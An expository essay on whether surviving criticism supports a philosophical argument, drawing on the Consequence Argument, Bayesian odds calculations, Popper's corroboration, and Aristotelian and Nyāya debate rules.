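# Survival under adversarial scrutiny as a test of philosophical arguments

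## What surviving criticism could show

Philosophers test arguments chiefly by raising objections to them. Some arguments fail within a few years, while others stay in dispute for decades or centuries because critics keep finding fault with them and competent people keep defending them. A modern example is the Consequence Argument, versions of which Peter van Inwagen published in 1975 and 1983. It concerns determinism, the thesis that the state of the world at one instant, together with the laws of nature, fixes its state at every other instant. In the informal version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism*, if determinism is true, whatever people do is a consequence of the laws and the distant past, so nobody can do anything other than what they do. Critics have attacked the argument for about fifty years, and it still has defenders. How much should that record raise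 the confidence of someone who has not yet taken a side?

John Stuart Mill thought that surviving criticism counts for a good deal. In *On Liberty*, he allowed people to presume an opinion true if "with every opportunity for contesting it, it has not been refuted", though he added that this leaves them well short of certainty. But in a recent paper, *The Problem of Unconceived Objections*, Mizrahi argues that defending a claim against any number of objections gives no evidence for it.

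An argument is sound if its premises are true and support its conclusion. A deductive argument must also be valid, which means that its conclusion cannot be false if its premises are true. An argument that is not sound is flawed. An objection is a reason to reject a premise, an inference or the conclusion. An argument survives if it still has competent defenders after sustained objection. Survival is therefore a fact about what people believe, and even the best experts can be wrong about whether an argument is sound. In *Knockdown Arguments*, Ballantyne (2013) gives the example of the luminiferous ether, a nonexistent medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light. He suggests that before Einstein's 1905 paper, they had arguments for the ether so strong that it would have been irrational to reject them.

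### The argument, its conclusion and the wider theory

Saying that an argument "still has defenders" can mean different things, and the history of the Consequence Argument shows how much these can differ. Van Inwagen's 1983 version uses an operator N, where "N p" means that p is true and nobody has, or ever had, any choice about whether p. Its rule alpha lets us infer N p whenever p is necessarily true, and its rule beta lets us infer N q from N p and N (if p then q).

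The argument applies to any truth, such as that a certain woman raised her hand this morning. If determinism holds, it is necessary that if the remote past was as it was, then, if the laws are as they are, she raised her hand. By alpha, nobody has a choice about that conditional. Nobody has a choice about the remote past or the laws either. Two applications of beta then show that nobody had a choice about whether she raised her hand.

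In 1996 Thomas McKay and David Johnson showed that beta is invalid. Alpha and beta together entail that if nobody has a choice about p or about q, then nobody has a choice about "p and q". Suppose I do not toss a coin but could have. The coin does not fall heads, and nobody could have ensured that it did. The same goes for tails. But I had a choice about whether it fell neither heads nor tails, since I could have tossed it.

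Van Inwagen responded by redefining the operator. Under his 2013 definition, a truth is "untouchable" if no human being has ever been able to act in such a way that it might then have been false. The coin case is no longer a counterexample, because a toss might have produced heads. Hausmann (2025), in *How to Make Beta Better*, argues that under this definition beta follows from the standard logic of statements about what would happen if things were different. He leaves open whether the premises about the past and the laws are true. He also reports that van Inwagen is now much less confident in the revised rule than he once was in the original, of which he was nearly certain.

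Van Inwagen's 1983 argument has failed, at least as he first stated it. A successor with the same name has survived, but its present definition goes back only to 2000, when Michael Huemer proposed an equivalent one. Fifty years of survival is too much to credit to the successor, because that count includes years when critics were attacking a different argument.

The 1996 criticism removed one proof of incompatibilism, the claim that free will and determinism cannot both exist, but did not show that the claim is false, because a true conclusion can have any number of bad arguments for it. A conclusion can also survive after every argument offered for it has failed. The word for it can stay in use while its meaning changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* records that many philosophers now use "incompatibilism" for a claim about moral responsibility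 instead of free will.

Philosophers use the conclusion, incompatibilism, to support two theories that contradict each other. Libertarians about free will accept incompatibilism and infer that determinism is false, while other philosophers accept it and deny that anyone has free will. Theories this broad are rarely abandoned. According to Chalmers, in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014), arguments mostly lead to "sophisticated disagreement", in which critics eliminate the crude versions of a theory, its supporters replace them with refined ones, and the general view survives.

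### How an argument survives

How an argument survived also matters. In the most favourable case, its defenders answered the objections, for instance by showing that a critic had misread a premise or that a supposed counterexample was not one. The argument is then unchanged, so critics have tested the same version that people now defend.

Defenders can also accept the unwelcome consequence, which philosophers call biting the bullet, or alter the claim, as van Inwagen did. An alteration may improve the claim, but it can also create a problem elsewhere in the argument. Hausmann concedes that, under the new definition, a barber who shaves himself counts as able to falsify the proposition that 2 + 2 = 5, simply because it is already false. He thinks this does not harm the proof. The philosopher Benjamin Schnieder had objected to technical notions of this sort, arguing that much of the argument's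 force comes from premises that look plausible in ordinary terms.

An argument may also survive because no capable critic tried to refute it. Mill mentioned together a challenge that nobody accepts and a challenge that somebody accepts and fails, but the second is much stronger evidence for the argument. Aberdein (2015), in an address about losing arguments, quotes Daniel Dennett's complaint that other philosophers have ignored arguments of his that he considers unanswerable. Such neglect would have protected a bad argument just as well. Aberdein also discusses people who are right but win only because their opponents argue badly. He says that they deserve to win, but that their winning is no evidence that they are right.

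Even an argument with many critics has been tested only by the critics who happened to exist. Nathan Ballantyne raises this worry by imagining "counterfactual philosophers", people who could easily have entered the field but did not. According to a summary on the philosophy blog Rationally Speaking (2012), he reasons that if such people had examined one's best arguments for a belief, they would very likely have come up with reasons to give up that belief. The worry is weaker in a field where hundreds of able critics with different training have already examined the argument than in one with a dozen critics who all studied in the same department.

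### The calculation

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, turns these considerations into a single comparison. In its odds form it reads:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of survival**

The odds that an argument is sound are the probability that it is sound divided by the probability that it is flawed. The prior odds are the odds one would give before learning whether the argument survived scrutiny, and the posterior odds are the odds one should give afterwards. The likelihood ratio of survival is the probability that a sound argument survives divided by the probability that a flawed one does.

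Suppose that an argument has a prior probability of 0.2 of being sound, which gives prior odds of 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. Suppose also that sound arguments of its kind survive criticism 90% of the time and flawed ones 10% of the time. If the argument survives, the likelihood ratio is 9, the posterior odds are 2.25, and the probability that it is sound rises to about 0.69. If flawed arguments instead survived 70% of the time, the ratio would be about 1.29 and the probability would rise to only about 0.24.

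If 200 of 1,000 arguments are sound and 180 of those survive criticism, the proportion of survivors that are sound depends on how often flawed arguments also survive. If 10% of the 800 flawed arguments survive, there are 80 flawed survivors, and most survivors are sound. If 70% survive, there are 560 flawed survivors, and the 180 sound arguments are a minority of all survivors.

| Share of flawed arguments that survive | Likelihood ratio | Probability that a survivor is sound |
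|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 0.20 |
| 70% | 1.29 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 0.31 |
| 30% | 3 | 0.43 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.69 |
| 1% | 90 | 0.96 |

The survival rate of sound arguments can make much less difference. It may be below 100%, since good ideas do sometimes lose. Aberdein mentions Aristarchus, who held in antiquity that the earth goes round the sun and lost to Ptolemy for lack of evidence. But the rate cannot exceed 100%, so the likelihood ratio cannot exceed one divided by the survival rate of flawed arguments. If flawed arguments survive 70% of the time, survival raises the probability that an argument is sound from 0.2 to only 0.26, even if every sound argument survives. Raising it from 0.2 to above 0.5 takes a ratio greater than 4, which requires flawed arguments to survive less than a quarter of the time.

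These figures are probabilities that the argument is sound. The conclusion of a deductive argument is at least as likely to be true, because a flawed argument may still have a true conclusion. If the argument has a 0.24 chance of being sound, and its conclusion would have an even chance of being true if the argument were flawed, then the conclusion has about a 0.62 chance of being true. The calculation also treats fifty years of criticism as one test. Whether a series of tests provides more support than one test alone is a separate question, on which Karl Popper had his own theory.

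### How often flawed arguments survive

Mizrahi in effect claims that the likelihood ratio is 1. He lists theories that seemed defensible until someone thought of an objection their supporters had missed, and infers that present theories probably face such objections too. Answering the known objections, he says, is like drawing a blue ball from an urn with one red ball and a hundred blue ones and replacing it with another blue ball, which leaves the chance of drawing red next time unchanged.

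The comparison assumes, without showing it, that every theory has the same inexhaustible stock of serious objections, whether the theory is true or false. If a sound argument has fewer of them than a flawed one, a long run of failed objections is more likely for the sound argument, and the ratio is above 1. Mizrahi's own list suggests this, since it consists of cases in which critics caught mistakes. John Locke's reply to Robert Filmer's defence of the divine right of kings appeared nine years after Filmer's book, and Popper's account of closeness to the truth lasted eleven years before several critics found it defective. Other cases were slower. Bertrand Russell set out his theory of names in 1905, and the book in which Saul Kripke attacked it dates from 1980. But Mizrahi lists only theories that critics faulted, so his examples cannot show how often critics catch mistakes.

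In *The No Alternatives Argument*, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2013) study when failing to find an alternative to a scientific theory confirms it. They approach the question through what scientists should believe about the number of alternatives. By the same reasoning, a failed search for objections supports an argument to the extent that critics could have found objections if the argument were flawed.

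For broad philosophical positions, Mizrahi's pessimism is nonetheless close to right. Compatibilism is the denial of incompatibilism, so exactly one of them is true. Both have kept competent defenders throughout the fifty years, so whichever is false has survived, and every deductive argument for it that still has defenders is flawed. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of philosophers at 99 leading departments, in which 59% accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, 14% libertarianism and 12% the view that there is no free will. In ethics, 26% favoured deontology, 24% consequentialism and 18% virtue ethics. If these three ethical positions are incompatible, at least two of them are false and still have many defenders.

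An argument's survival depends partly on whose judgment is counted. In a passage quoted in *Evil and Philosophical Failure*, van Inwagen doubts that any argument for a substantive philosophical conclusion could convert a determined opponent, "however rational". A refutation is itself an argument, so on this view it will seldom change a determined defender's mind either. Van Inwagen therefore prefers a standard on which, as Hanna states it, an argument succeeds if a proponent in an ideal debate could use it to convince an impartial audience of its conclusion. Real philosophy has no such audience, but Chalmers observes that arguments have more effect on newcomers and people with weak commitments. Whether an argument keeps persuading such people is probably better evidence of its merit than whether its existing defenders still accept it.

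Surviving criticism is stronger evidence for a precise claim than for a general outlook, because a single counterexample can refute a precise claim, while a general outlook can give up one part and keep the rest. Chalmers counts the thesis that knowledge is more than justified true belief among the few on which philosophers have largely converged. Edmund Gettier's 1963 paper supplied the decisive counterexamples to the opposing view, that justified true belief is enough for knowledge. McKay and Johnson's coin example is a similar counterexample to rule beta.

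Philosophers cannot measure how often flawed arguments survive criticism by studying philosophy alone, because they would already have to know which surviving arguments are flawed. Disputes with known answers provide better evidence. Mathematicians and physicists eventually found the faults in some long-admired arguments, and psychologists and AI researchers have run debates on questions whose answers they knew beforehand. Researchers can use these cases to see what lets a mistake last and what exposes it.

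## Popper's corroboration and its use in philosophy

The philosopher of science Karl Popper used the term "corroboration" for what a hypothesis gains when attempts to refute it fail. Only severe tests can corroborate a hypothesis, and in his view even passing a long series of them does not make it probable.

### The 1919 eclipse

Popper's favourite example of a severe test was the 1919 test of Einstein's theory of gravitation. The theory implies that the sun bends passing starlight, so stars near the sun's edge appear shifted slightly outwards. Astronomers at the time could photograph such stars only during a total eclipse, and they measured the shift by comparing that photograph with one of the same stars taken at night. Einstein predicted a shift of about 1.75 arcseconds at the sun's edge (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). Newton's theory gives about half as much if gravity pulls on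 light as it pulls on matter, and no shift if gravity does not act on light. British expeditions to Brazil and the island of Príncipe obtained about 1.98 and 1.61 arcseconds respectively. A second telescope in Brazil gave about 0.9, close to the larger Newtonian value, but the astronomers gave this result little weight because the images were blurred, which they blamed on the sun's heat.

Popper (1962), in *Conjectures and Refutations*, recalls being most impressed by the risk in Einstein's prediction. A clear absence of the shift would have refuted the theory, and everybody before Einstein would have expected no shift. Popper contrasts this with Alfred Adler's psychology, which traced behaviour to feelings of inferiority. If one man pushes a child into the water to drown it and another gives his life trying to save the child, an Adlerian could say that the first needed to prove that he dared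 to commit a crime, and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue. Popper could think of no behaviour that Adler's theory would fail to explain, and he concluded that no behaviour supported it.

A test is severe if people who did not assume the hypothesis would expect the hypothesis to fail it. Severity matters much more for corroboration than the number of favourable cases. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper (1959) compares "All crows are black" with the physicist Robert Millikan's value for the charge of the electron. People have observed black crows far more often than they have measured the charge, but Popper judges Millikan's hypothesis the better corroborated because a precise number could turn out wrong in more ways.

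### A measure of corroboration

In an appendix to the same book, Popper proposed several formulas for the degree to which evidence *e* corroborates a hypothesis *h*. One of the simplest is:

**C(h, e) = [P(e|h) − P(e)] / [P(e|h) − P(h and e) + P(e)]**

P(e|h) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. P(e) is its probability without assuming that the hypothesis is true or false, and P(h and e) is the probability that both are true. The numerator is positive if the hypothesis makes the evidence more probable and negative if it makes it less probable. The denominator keeps the result between −1, when the evidence refutes the hypothesis, and 1. The formula accounts for severity through P(e), since evidence that was unlikely in advance gives a higher value.

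Popper gives the example of an object that is equally likely to be blue, green, red or yellow. The evidence is that it is not yellow, so P(e) is 0.75. For the hypothesis that the object is blue, P(e|h) is 1 and P(h and e) is 0.25, so its corroboration is (1 − 0.75) / (1 − 0.25 + 0.75), or about 0.17. For the hypothesis that the object is not red, the same formula gives about −0.09. "Blue" has the higher corroboration because the evidence raised its probability from 1/4 to 1/3, while it lowered the probability of "not red" from 3/4 to 2/3. "Not red" is still the more probable hypothesis.

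The formula fits poorly with Popper's view that bold hypotheses, which say a lot and are therefore improbable at the outset, can earn more corroboration than cautious ones. If two hypotheses make the evidence equally probable, and the evidence favours both, the formula gives the higher value to the one that was more probable beforehand. Sprenger (2015), in *Two Impossibility Results for Measures of Corroboration*, proves that no measure built from these probabilities can both satisfy a modest requirement to reward successful prediction and let the less probable hypothesis do at least as well in some such cases. *Popper's measure of corroboration and P(h|b)* (2013) adds that Popper's measure is inapplicable if, as he also argued, universal laws have a probability of zero on any evidence.

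Popper did not think a formula could fully capture corroboration. He counted a formula's result as corroboration only if the evidence came from sincere attempts to refute the hypothesis, and he admitted that nobody can completely formalise a sincere and ingenious attempt.

### Past tests and future success

Popper had two main reasons for denying that corroboration makes a hypothesis probable. The first is that adding content to a hypothesis cannot make it more probable. "It will rain at noon tomorrow" has more content than "It will rain tomorrow" and can be false in more ways, so it cannot be the more probable of the two, whatever the evidence. Anyone who wants high probability should therefore say as little as possible, whereas scientists look for theories that have a lot of content and have stood up to tests.

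His second reason concerns induction, the inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. Inferring that a theory will probably keep succeeding requires a principle that links past success to future success. Supporting that principle by its own past success requires a further principle, and so on without end. Popper therefore treated corroboration as a statement about tests up to a given date. In a later definition that Sprenger quotes, he called it "an evaluating report of past performance".

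The philosopher Wesley Salmon objected that people need predictions to act. An engineer, for example, has to choose a theory for calculating whether a bridge will stand. If corroboration is no indication of how a theory will perform in the future, the engineer has no more reason to use the best-corroborated theory than an untested one. Popper and his followers replied that it is rational to prefer the theory that has best stood up to criticism because, although this doesn't guarantee success, nobody can offer a better basis for the choice. Sprenger likewise describes corroboration as a guide to practical preference, for example when choosing which hypothesis to base the next experiment on.

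This reply does not seem to answer Salmon's objection. A scientist can base an experiment on a theory without trusting it, but an engineer building a bridge has to trust the theory behind the design. Choosing the best-tested theory for the bridge makes sense only if past success has some bearing on future success, which Popper refused to assume. Someone deciding whether to believe a long-disputed argument is in much the same position as the engineer. A Popperian appraisal lists the attacks the argument has withstood but leaves open how confident that person should be. Bayes' rule gives a degree of confidence, but only to people willing to assign the probabilities it requires.

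The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo keeps Popper's emphasis on severe tests but, unlike him, draws positive conclusions from them. In *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996), she holds that data support a claim if they fit it and the test would probably have produced a worse fit had the claim been false. The better Brazilian telescope could probably have distinguished the shift Einstein predicted from the Newtonian shift, which is half as large, so its result supports a claim about how much the sun bends light. It lends much less support to the rest of Einstein's theory, because a rival theory could predict the same bending and differ elsewhere. Mayo does not assign probabilities to hypotheses, but her condition concerns how often a false claim would pass, which is also the quantity that matters most in the calculation with odds.

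### What an objection puts at risk

Popper thought that philosophers and scientists share one method, which is to state a problem clearly and examine the proposed solutions critically. A philosopher who proposes a rule of inference takes the same kind of risk as a scientist who proposes a theory, because the philosopher in effect predicts that nobody will find a case in which the rule's premises are true and its conclusion false. Van Inwagen took that risk with rule beta, and McKay and Johnson found such a case, involving a coin.

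A critic in philosophy usually offers a judgment about an imagined case rather than an observation. Frances, in *Worrisome Skepticism about Philosophy*, compares an unanswered objection to experimental data that conflict with a theory, as when the theory predicts 878 degrees and extensive measurements all fall between 830 and 835. He says that a scientist would be foolish to keep the theory without independent grounds for distrusting the data or a huge body of evidence supporting it. In 1919 the astronomers had independent grounds for discounting one telescope, because its images were visibly blurred. A philosopher who dismisses a judgment about a case often has no reason except that it conflicts with the argument.

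Defenders can also accept whatever consequence the critic points out. If they would accept any consequence, their argument can't be refuted, and as with Adler's psychology, its survival does little to support it. Popper therefore wanted the parties to agree beforehand which observations would refute a theory, and he asked whether psychoanalysts had ever discussed what would refute psychoanalysis. Philosophers seldom say in advance which verdict about which case would make them give up an argument. When they do, a failed objection is much better evidence for the argument.

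### Is defending a claim a way of supporting it?

Some writers on reasoning treat survival as support without asking how risky the test was. *Responding To Objections* (2006) quotes a textbook passage in which Meiland writes that "a possible reason that survives serious objections is a good reason" for a belief. Mizrahi, who denies that defending a claim ever supports it, modelled his case on Kyle Stanford's argument about science. Stanford argued that past scientists typically failed to think of alternatives that the evidence supported just as well as the theories they accepted, so present scientists probably do too. Mizrahi makes the same argument about serious objections to philosophical theories, and concludes that we should probably not believe present ones.

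Mizrahi illustrates the point with William Alston's 1986 paper "Perceiving God", which argues that perceiving God can help justify beliefs about God. Alston answers seven objections, but Mizrahi cites two more that Alston missed. One is that similar experiences lead some people to believe that God does not exist or that any higher powers are indifferent or hostile.

Mizrahi's historical premise rests on eight cases, all theories that critics faulted, and he gives no rule for choosing them. To find out what typically happens, one would need a sample chosen without regard to outcome, such as every thesis defended in a certain journal in 1950, and a standard for judging which later objections were serious. In several of his cases, he counts an objection as serious because many philosophers consider it serious.

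Even a representative record of failure would show only that few philosophical theories are free of serious objections, which is a reason to start with low odds. Answering objections could still support a theory, because that depends on the likelihood ratio, which can be high when the starting odds are low. If a theory starts with a probability of 0.05 and passes a test with a likelihood ratio of 9, its probability rises to about 0.32. That may still be too low for belief, as Mizrahi says, but it is a large increase.

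Mizrahi's thesis is more convincing for papers like Alston's. Authors who choose which objections to answer will tend to choose ones they can answer, so a flawed paper may contain about as many successful replies as a sound one. The thesis is less convincing when a capable critic looks for a flaw and fails. Suppose such a critic would find a flaw in a flawed argument one time in five and would never mistake a sound argument for a flawed one. Her failure then has a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.8, or 1.25, and raises the probability that the argument is sound from, say, 0.2 to about 0.24. This is weak evidence, but Mizrahi's thesis implies that it is no evidence.

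Based on two decades of experience, Frances expects that if a decent number of experts had time to consider his future arguments or views, they would find problems he could not deal with satisfactorily in at least 90% of cases. This is his impression of his own career, and he does not claim that the figure holds for everyone. The problems are serious but fall short of refutation, and journals published almost all of the papers. He doubts that most authors later find the missing answers. The hardest objection is often that a rival theory has comparable strengths and weaknesses, and such rivals seldom go away.

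If his figure held for philosophy in general, at most 10% of arguments would survive expert scrutiny without a serious unanswered problem. Suppose again that 20% of arguments are sound. Then at most 12.5% of the flawed arguments and at most half of the sound ones could pass this strict test. Passing could therefore be good evidence that an argument is sound, but few arguments would pass. It is far easier for an argument to keep competent defenders, because philosophers often go on defending views whose problems they cannot solve.

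### Twenty critics

Popper thought that the first successful tests of a theory count for far more than later ones, unless the later ones come from a new field of application. Similarly, the first critics of an argument can count for more than later ones. Suppose an argument has a prior probability of 0.2 of being sound, and a sound argument survives 90% of the time. Twenty critics examine it, and each independently has a probability of 0.2 of finding a given flaw.

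The probability that all twenty critics miss the flaw is 0.8 to the twentieth power, or about 0.0115. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.0115, or about 78, so twenty mediocre critics together make a very severe test. Survival multiplies the prior odds of 0.25 by this ratio, which raises the probability that the argument is sound to about 0.95.

Suppose that 30% of flawed arguments have a flaw that none of these critics can see because they share a blind spot. As students, they may all have learned the same assumption, just as Kant's early readers had learned that Euclid's geometry was the only one. The probability that a flawed argument survives is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.0115, or about 0.31. The ratio falls to about 2.9, and the probability that the argument is sound reaches only about 0.42. The table gives the result for other numbers of critics, keeping the survival rate of sound arguments at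 90%.

| Number of critics | Probability that a survivor is sound, with no shared blind spot | The same, if 30% of flawed arguments have a flaw in a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| 40 | 0.999 | 0.43 |

With the blind spot, more critics of the same kind cannot raise the probability above 0.43. A critic with different training, the counterpart of Popper's test in a new field, can raise it higher. Suppose a twenty-first critic finds ordinary flaws as often as the others do but also has an even chance of finding a flaw in their blind spot. If she finds nothing, the probability rises from 0.42 to about 0.59.

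These figures also depend on the assumption that defenders abandon an argument once a critic has found the flaw. Frances's experience suggests that they often don't. If they kept defending the argument in half of such cases, flawed arguments would survive about 51% of the time even without a blind spot, and surviving the twenty critics would raise the probability from 0.2 to only about 0.31.

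## Ancient rules for debating toward truth rather than victory

A philosopher can keep defending a failed argument because no rule requires anyone to concede. In the formal debates of ancient Greece and India, rules set in advance what counted as losing. Two detailed sets of these rules survive. One is in Aristotle's *Topics* and *On Sophistical Refutations*, from the fourth century BCE. The other is in the *Nyāya-sūtra*, the founding text of the Nyāya school of Indian logic. That text probably reached its present form in the early centuries CE. Aristotle and the Nyāya philosophers both distinguished debating for truth from debating for victory, and recognized that the wrong side could win.

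### Questioner and answerer

In Aristotle's debates, the answerer takes up a thesis and the questioner attacks it by asking yes-or-no questions, each proposing a premise. If the answers together entail that the thesis is false, the questioner has refuted the answerer. Suppose the thesis is that courage is always good. The questioner might get the answerer to grant that nothing that is always good helps people do harm, and then that courage helps burglars do harm. It follows that courage is not always good. The answerer could have prevented this by rejecting the first premise, and Aristotle advises answerers to look for a counterexample whenever the questioner proposes a general claim.

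An answerer who refused to grant any premise could never lose. In *Topics*, Aristotle therefore proposes rules about what to grant, and says that nobody before him had laid down any for discussions held in a spirit of inquiry. He holds that a good argument moves from more accepted claims to less accepted ones. If most people reject the thesis, the questioner's conclusion is popular, so the answerer should grant only premises that are even more widely accepted. If most people accept the thesis, the questioner's conclusion is unpopular, so the answerer should grant every widely accepted premise, and also any unpopular one that people reject less firmly than that conclusion. Answerers need not believe what they defend. Someone defending Heraclitus's view that good and evil are the same should answer as Heraclitus would, much as organisations today ask a member to argue against a plan.

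Aristotle distinguishes taking up a wrong position from defending a position badly. An answerer who falls into absurdity should try to make it appear that the position is to blame, and onlookers have to decide whether it is.

Under Aristotle's definition of refutation, the questioner must contradict the thesis itself, not merely its wording. The contradiction must follow necessarily from what the answerer granted, without assuming the point at issue, and must concern the same respect, relation, manner and time. For example, showing that two is double one but not double three does not refute the claim that two is a double.

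Even a genuine refutation shows only that the thesis conflicts with premises the answerer has granted, so either the thesis or at least one premise is false. How strongly it counts against the thesis depends on how likely the premises are. If an onlooker gives each of four premises a probability of 0.9, the probability that all four are true is at least 0.6, so the probability of the thesis is at most 0.4. If only the answerer believes the premises, the onlooker may learn nothing about the thesis. Aristotle accepts that questioners must sometimes attack a true thesis, which requires false premises. He also allows them to use false premises against a false thesis if the answerer believes those premises.

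Aristotle calls debate a common undertaking and says that anyone who obstructs it is a bad partner. The French scholar Jacques Brunschwig inferred that debate was a game without winners and losers, in which the two parties jointly tested whether a proposition was consistent. According to *Vencedores e derrotados no debate dialético de acordo com Aristóteles* (2024), this reading makes it hard to explain why Aristotle recommends deceptive tactics to questioners. If that criticism is right, even a debate that followed his rules was partly a test of the debaters' skill.

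### A dog for a father

Eristic is argument that aims at victory rather than truth. Aristotle, in *On Sophistical Refutations*, compares it to fouling in a race. Eristic debaters use premises that only seem to be widely accepted, or reasoning that only seems to reach its conclusion. They argue at length so that the answerer loses track, argue quickly so that the answerer cannot look ahead, or provoke the answerer to anger. Aristotle considers it one of their most unfair tricks to announce a conclusion as proved when they have proved nothing.

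Plato, in *Euthydemus*, portrays two brothers, Euthydemus and Dionysodorus, who teach this kind of argument. Dionysodorus tries it on a young man called Ctesippus:

1. Ctesippus has a dog, and the dog is the father of puppies.
2. The dog is Ctesippus's.
3. So the dog is a father, and it is Ctesippus's.
4. So the dog is Ctesippus's father, and the puppies are his brothers.

Ctesippus then admits that he beats the dog, and Dionysodorus concludes that he beats his own father.

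The premises are true and step 3 only joins them, so the mistake must be in the move from step 3 to step 4. The same move works with many other words. If something is a cloak and is yours, it is your cloak. The move fails with "father" because "your father" means the one who begot you, and the dog is Ctesippus's only in the sense that he owns it.

Aristotle rejects the diagnosis a modern reader would probably give, that "yours" is ambiguous between ownership and kinship. He argues that nobody speaking literally calls a slave child "the master's child" merely because the master owns the child, so the phrase does not have two literal meanings. Of his thirteen types of fallacy, six depend on language and seven do not, and he puts the dog argument among the seven, under "accident". An accident is something that happens to be true of a thing, as this dog happens to be a father. The fallacy is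 to assume that whatever is true of the thing is also true of it under that description. In his parallel case, a statue can be mine and be a work of art without being my work of art, since someone else may have made it.

Aristotle accepts a reply as a solution only if it identifies the fault in the reasoning and works against every argument with the same fault. Proving the conclusion false is not enough, since someone could prove ten thousand times that things move, he says, without solving Zeno's argument that motion is impossible. When Dionysodorus argues in Plato's *Euthydemus* that Ctesippus's father is a dog, Ctesippus knows the conclusion is false, but he replies with jokes and never says which step is wrong. An argument can therefore go unanswered in a debate even though everyone present knows it is unsound.

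Earlier in the dialogue, Euthydemus asks a boy, Cleinias, whether the wise or the ignorant learn, and Dionysodorus whispers to Socrates that the boy will lose whichever he answers. Cleinias chooses the wise. Euthydemus makes him admit that pupils do not yet know what they are learning, so the learners must be ignorant. Dionysodorus immediately points out that when a teacher dictates, the clever boys are the ones who learn. Aristotle attributes this kind of argument to an ambiguity in the Greek verb for "learn", which can mean acquiring knowledge or using it to understand something. Plato has Socrates remark that the brothers can refute any statement, true or false, and if that were literally so, losing to them would be no evidence against a thesis.

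Answerers had tricks too. Aristotle advises those who face eristic opponents to alter their terms where opinion is divided, because the change "will make the position irrefutable". He also thinks it fair, though "not good form", to use any means against people who will do anything to avoid seeming beaten. A thesis that survived such a debate may have done so because its defender changed the wording.

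### Vāda, jalpa and vitaṇḍā

Tradition ascribes the *Nyāya-sūtra* to a sage named Gautama. Its sentences are so short that readers depend on the commentary that Vātsyāyana wrote in about the fifth century. *Nyaya philosophy* (Gangopadhyaya, 1967) translates the first of the *Nyāya-sūtra*'s five books with this commentary, and Jha (1939) translates the whole.

Nyāya debaters argued in a standard five-part form. One stock example concerns whether sound is eternal, which mattered because the rival Mīmāṃsā school held that the words of the Vedas, the oldest Hindu scriptures, are eternal. A debater states the thesis (sound is not eternal), the reason (because it is produced) and an example (whatever is produced is not eternal, like a pot). The debater then applies the example to the case (sound is produced too) and restates the thesis as the conclusion.

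Gautama defines three kinds of debate:

- **Vāda** is debate for the sake of truth. The two sides take opposing theses and argue by the accepted means of knowledge, such as perception and inference, using the five-part form and without contradicting their own doctrines. Suitable partners are teachers, fellow students and other people who seek the truth without envy.
- **Jalpa** is debate for the sake of victory. It has the same form, but the debaters may also use quibbles and futile objections, and may win on any of the technical grounds of defeat.
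- **Vitaṇḍā** is jalpa in which one side attacks the opponent's thesis without establishing a thesis of its own. *Indian Logic Part 03* translates the word as "Empty Objection-mongering".

Vātsyāyana's example of a quibble depends on the Sanskrit word *nava*, which means both "new" and "nine". When someone remarks that a boy has a new blanket, the quibbler objects that the boy has only one blanket, not nine. A futile objection relies on a mere likeness. An opponent might say that sound must be eternal like space because both are intangible, without showing that intangible things are always eternal.

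### Grounds of defeat

The last book of the *Nyāya-sūtra* lists twenty-two grounds of defeat (*nigrahasthāna*), faults for which a debater loses. Gautama traces them all to misunderstanding or to a failure to understand. Some concern the argument and others the debater's performance.

In Nyāya's rules, one way to lose a debate is to damage one's own thesis. In Vātsyāyana's example, a debater argues that sound is not eternal because the senses perceive it, as they perceive a pot. The opponent replies that the senses also perceive universals, such as the general feature of being a pot, which Nyāya holds to be eternal. The debater answers, "Then let the pot be eternal too", and loses, because the argument relied on the pot as an example of something that is not eternal. Nyāya philosophers also held that sound is not eternal, so the debater loses while defending a thesis they considered true.

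A debater also loses by failing to restate the opponent's argument after the opponent has said it three times and the audience has understood it. The rule makes sense because a debater who cannot repeat an argument can hardly answer it. But a loss on this ground does not show whether the disputed claim, such as that sound is eternal, is true.

A debater also loses by overlooking a fault that the opponent has committed. Vātsyāyana has the assembly announce this defeat, since the opponent will not reveal their own fault. The assembly therefore has to include people who can spot a fault that both debaters have missed or kept quiet about.

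Vātsyāyana allows only some of these grounds for defeat in vāda, including omitting one of the five parts of an argument and giving a reason that contradicts one's own doctrine. These faults lie in the argument, so pointing them out helps both sides improve it. A win in vāda is therefore better evidence for the winner's thesis than a win in jalpa, where a lapse of memory can decide the result.

### Thorns around a seedling

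Nyāya philosophers were interested in truth, but they also taught jalpa and vitaṇḍā as ways to defend it. The *Nyāya-sūtra* compares them to the thorny branches that a farmer puts round a seedbed to protect the shoots. According to Vātsyāyana, they are for people who are still working towards a firm knowledge of the truth, and should be used to protect knowledge, not to gain money or fame. A student who meets an opponent like Dionysodorus might otherwise give up a true belief just because he can't think of a quick answer.

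But the permission to defend a belief in this way is harmless only if the belief is true, and debaters who are wrong usually think they are right. If students of every school defend their teachers' doctrines like this, false doctrines will survive debate about as often as true ones. The permission may also be a later addition to the theory of debate. Preisendanz, in *Debate and Independent Reasoning vs. Tradition*, observes that this passage groups jalpa and vitaṇḍā together as contentious discourse, a category that the first book does not mention, and concludes that the passage comes from another text.

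### Debating without a thesis

Vātsyāyana doubts that anyone can coherently practise vitaṇḍā without holding a view. He asks what such debaters are trying to achieve. If they name a purpose and accept it as their position, they have a thesis. If they say they only want to point out the opponent's errors, they still assume that there are errors, someone to recognise them and a means of doing so. If they accept none of this, he sees no reason to listen to them. He concludes that they have a position but decline to establish it.

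The Buddhist philosopher Nāgārjuna, who probably wrote in the second century, argued that nothing has a nature of its own. His opponents replied that his statement must then lack one too and so could not refute anything. He answered that this would be a fault only if he had put forward a thesis, and he said he had not. In the twelfth century Śrīharṣa, a philosopher of the Advaita Vedānta school, argued that people can debate without first agreeing that there are any means of knowledge, as long as they follow the same rules of debate.

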